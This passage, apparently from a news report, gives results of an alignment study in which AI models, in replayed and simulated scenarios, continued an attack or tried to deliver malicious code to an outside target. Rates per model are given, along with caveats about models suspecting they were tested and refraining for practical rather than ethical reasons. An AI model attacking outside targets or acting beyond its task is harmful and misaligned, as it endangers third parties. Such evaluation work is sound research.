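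Newer Claude models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replay. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement reflects better alignment.

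In contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its output described the tool results as fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate of 0 per cent is also weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because its reasoning for not completing an attack was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task.
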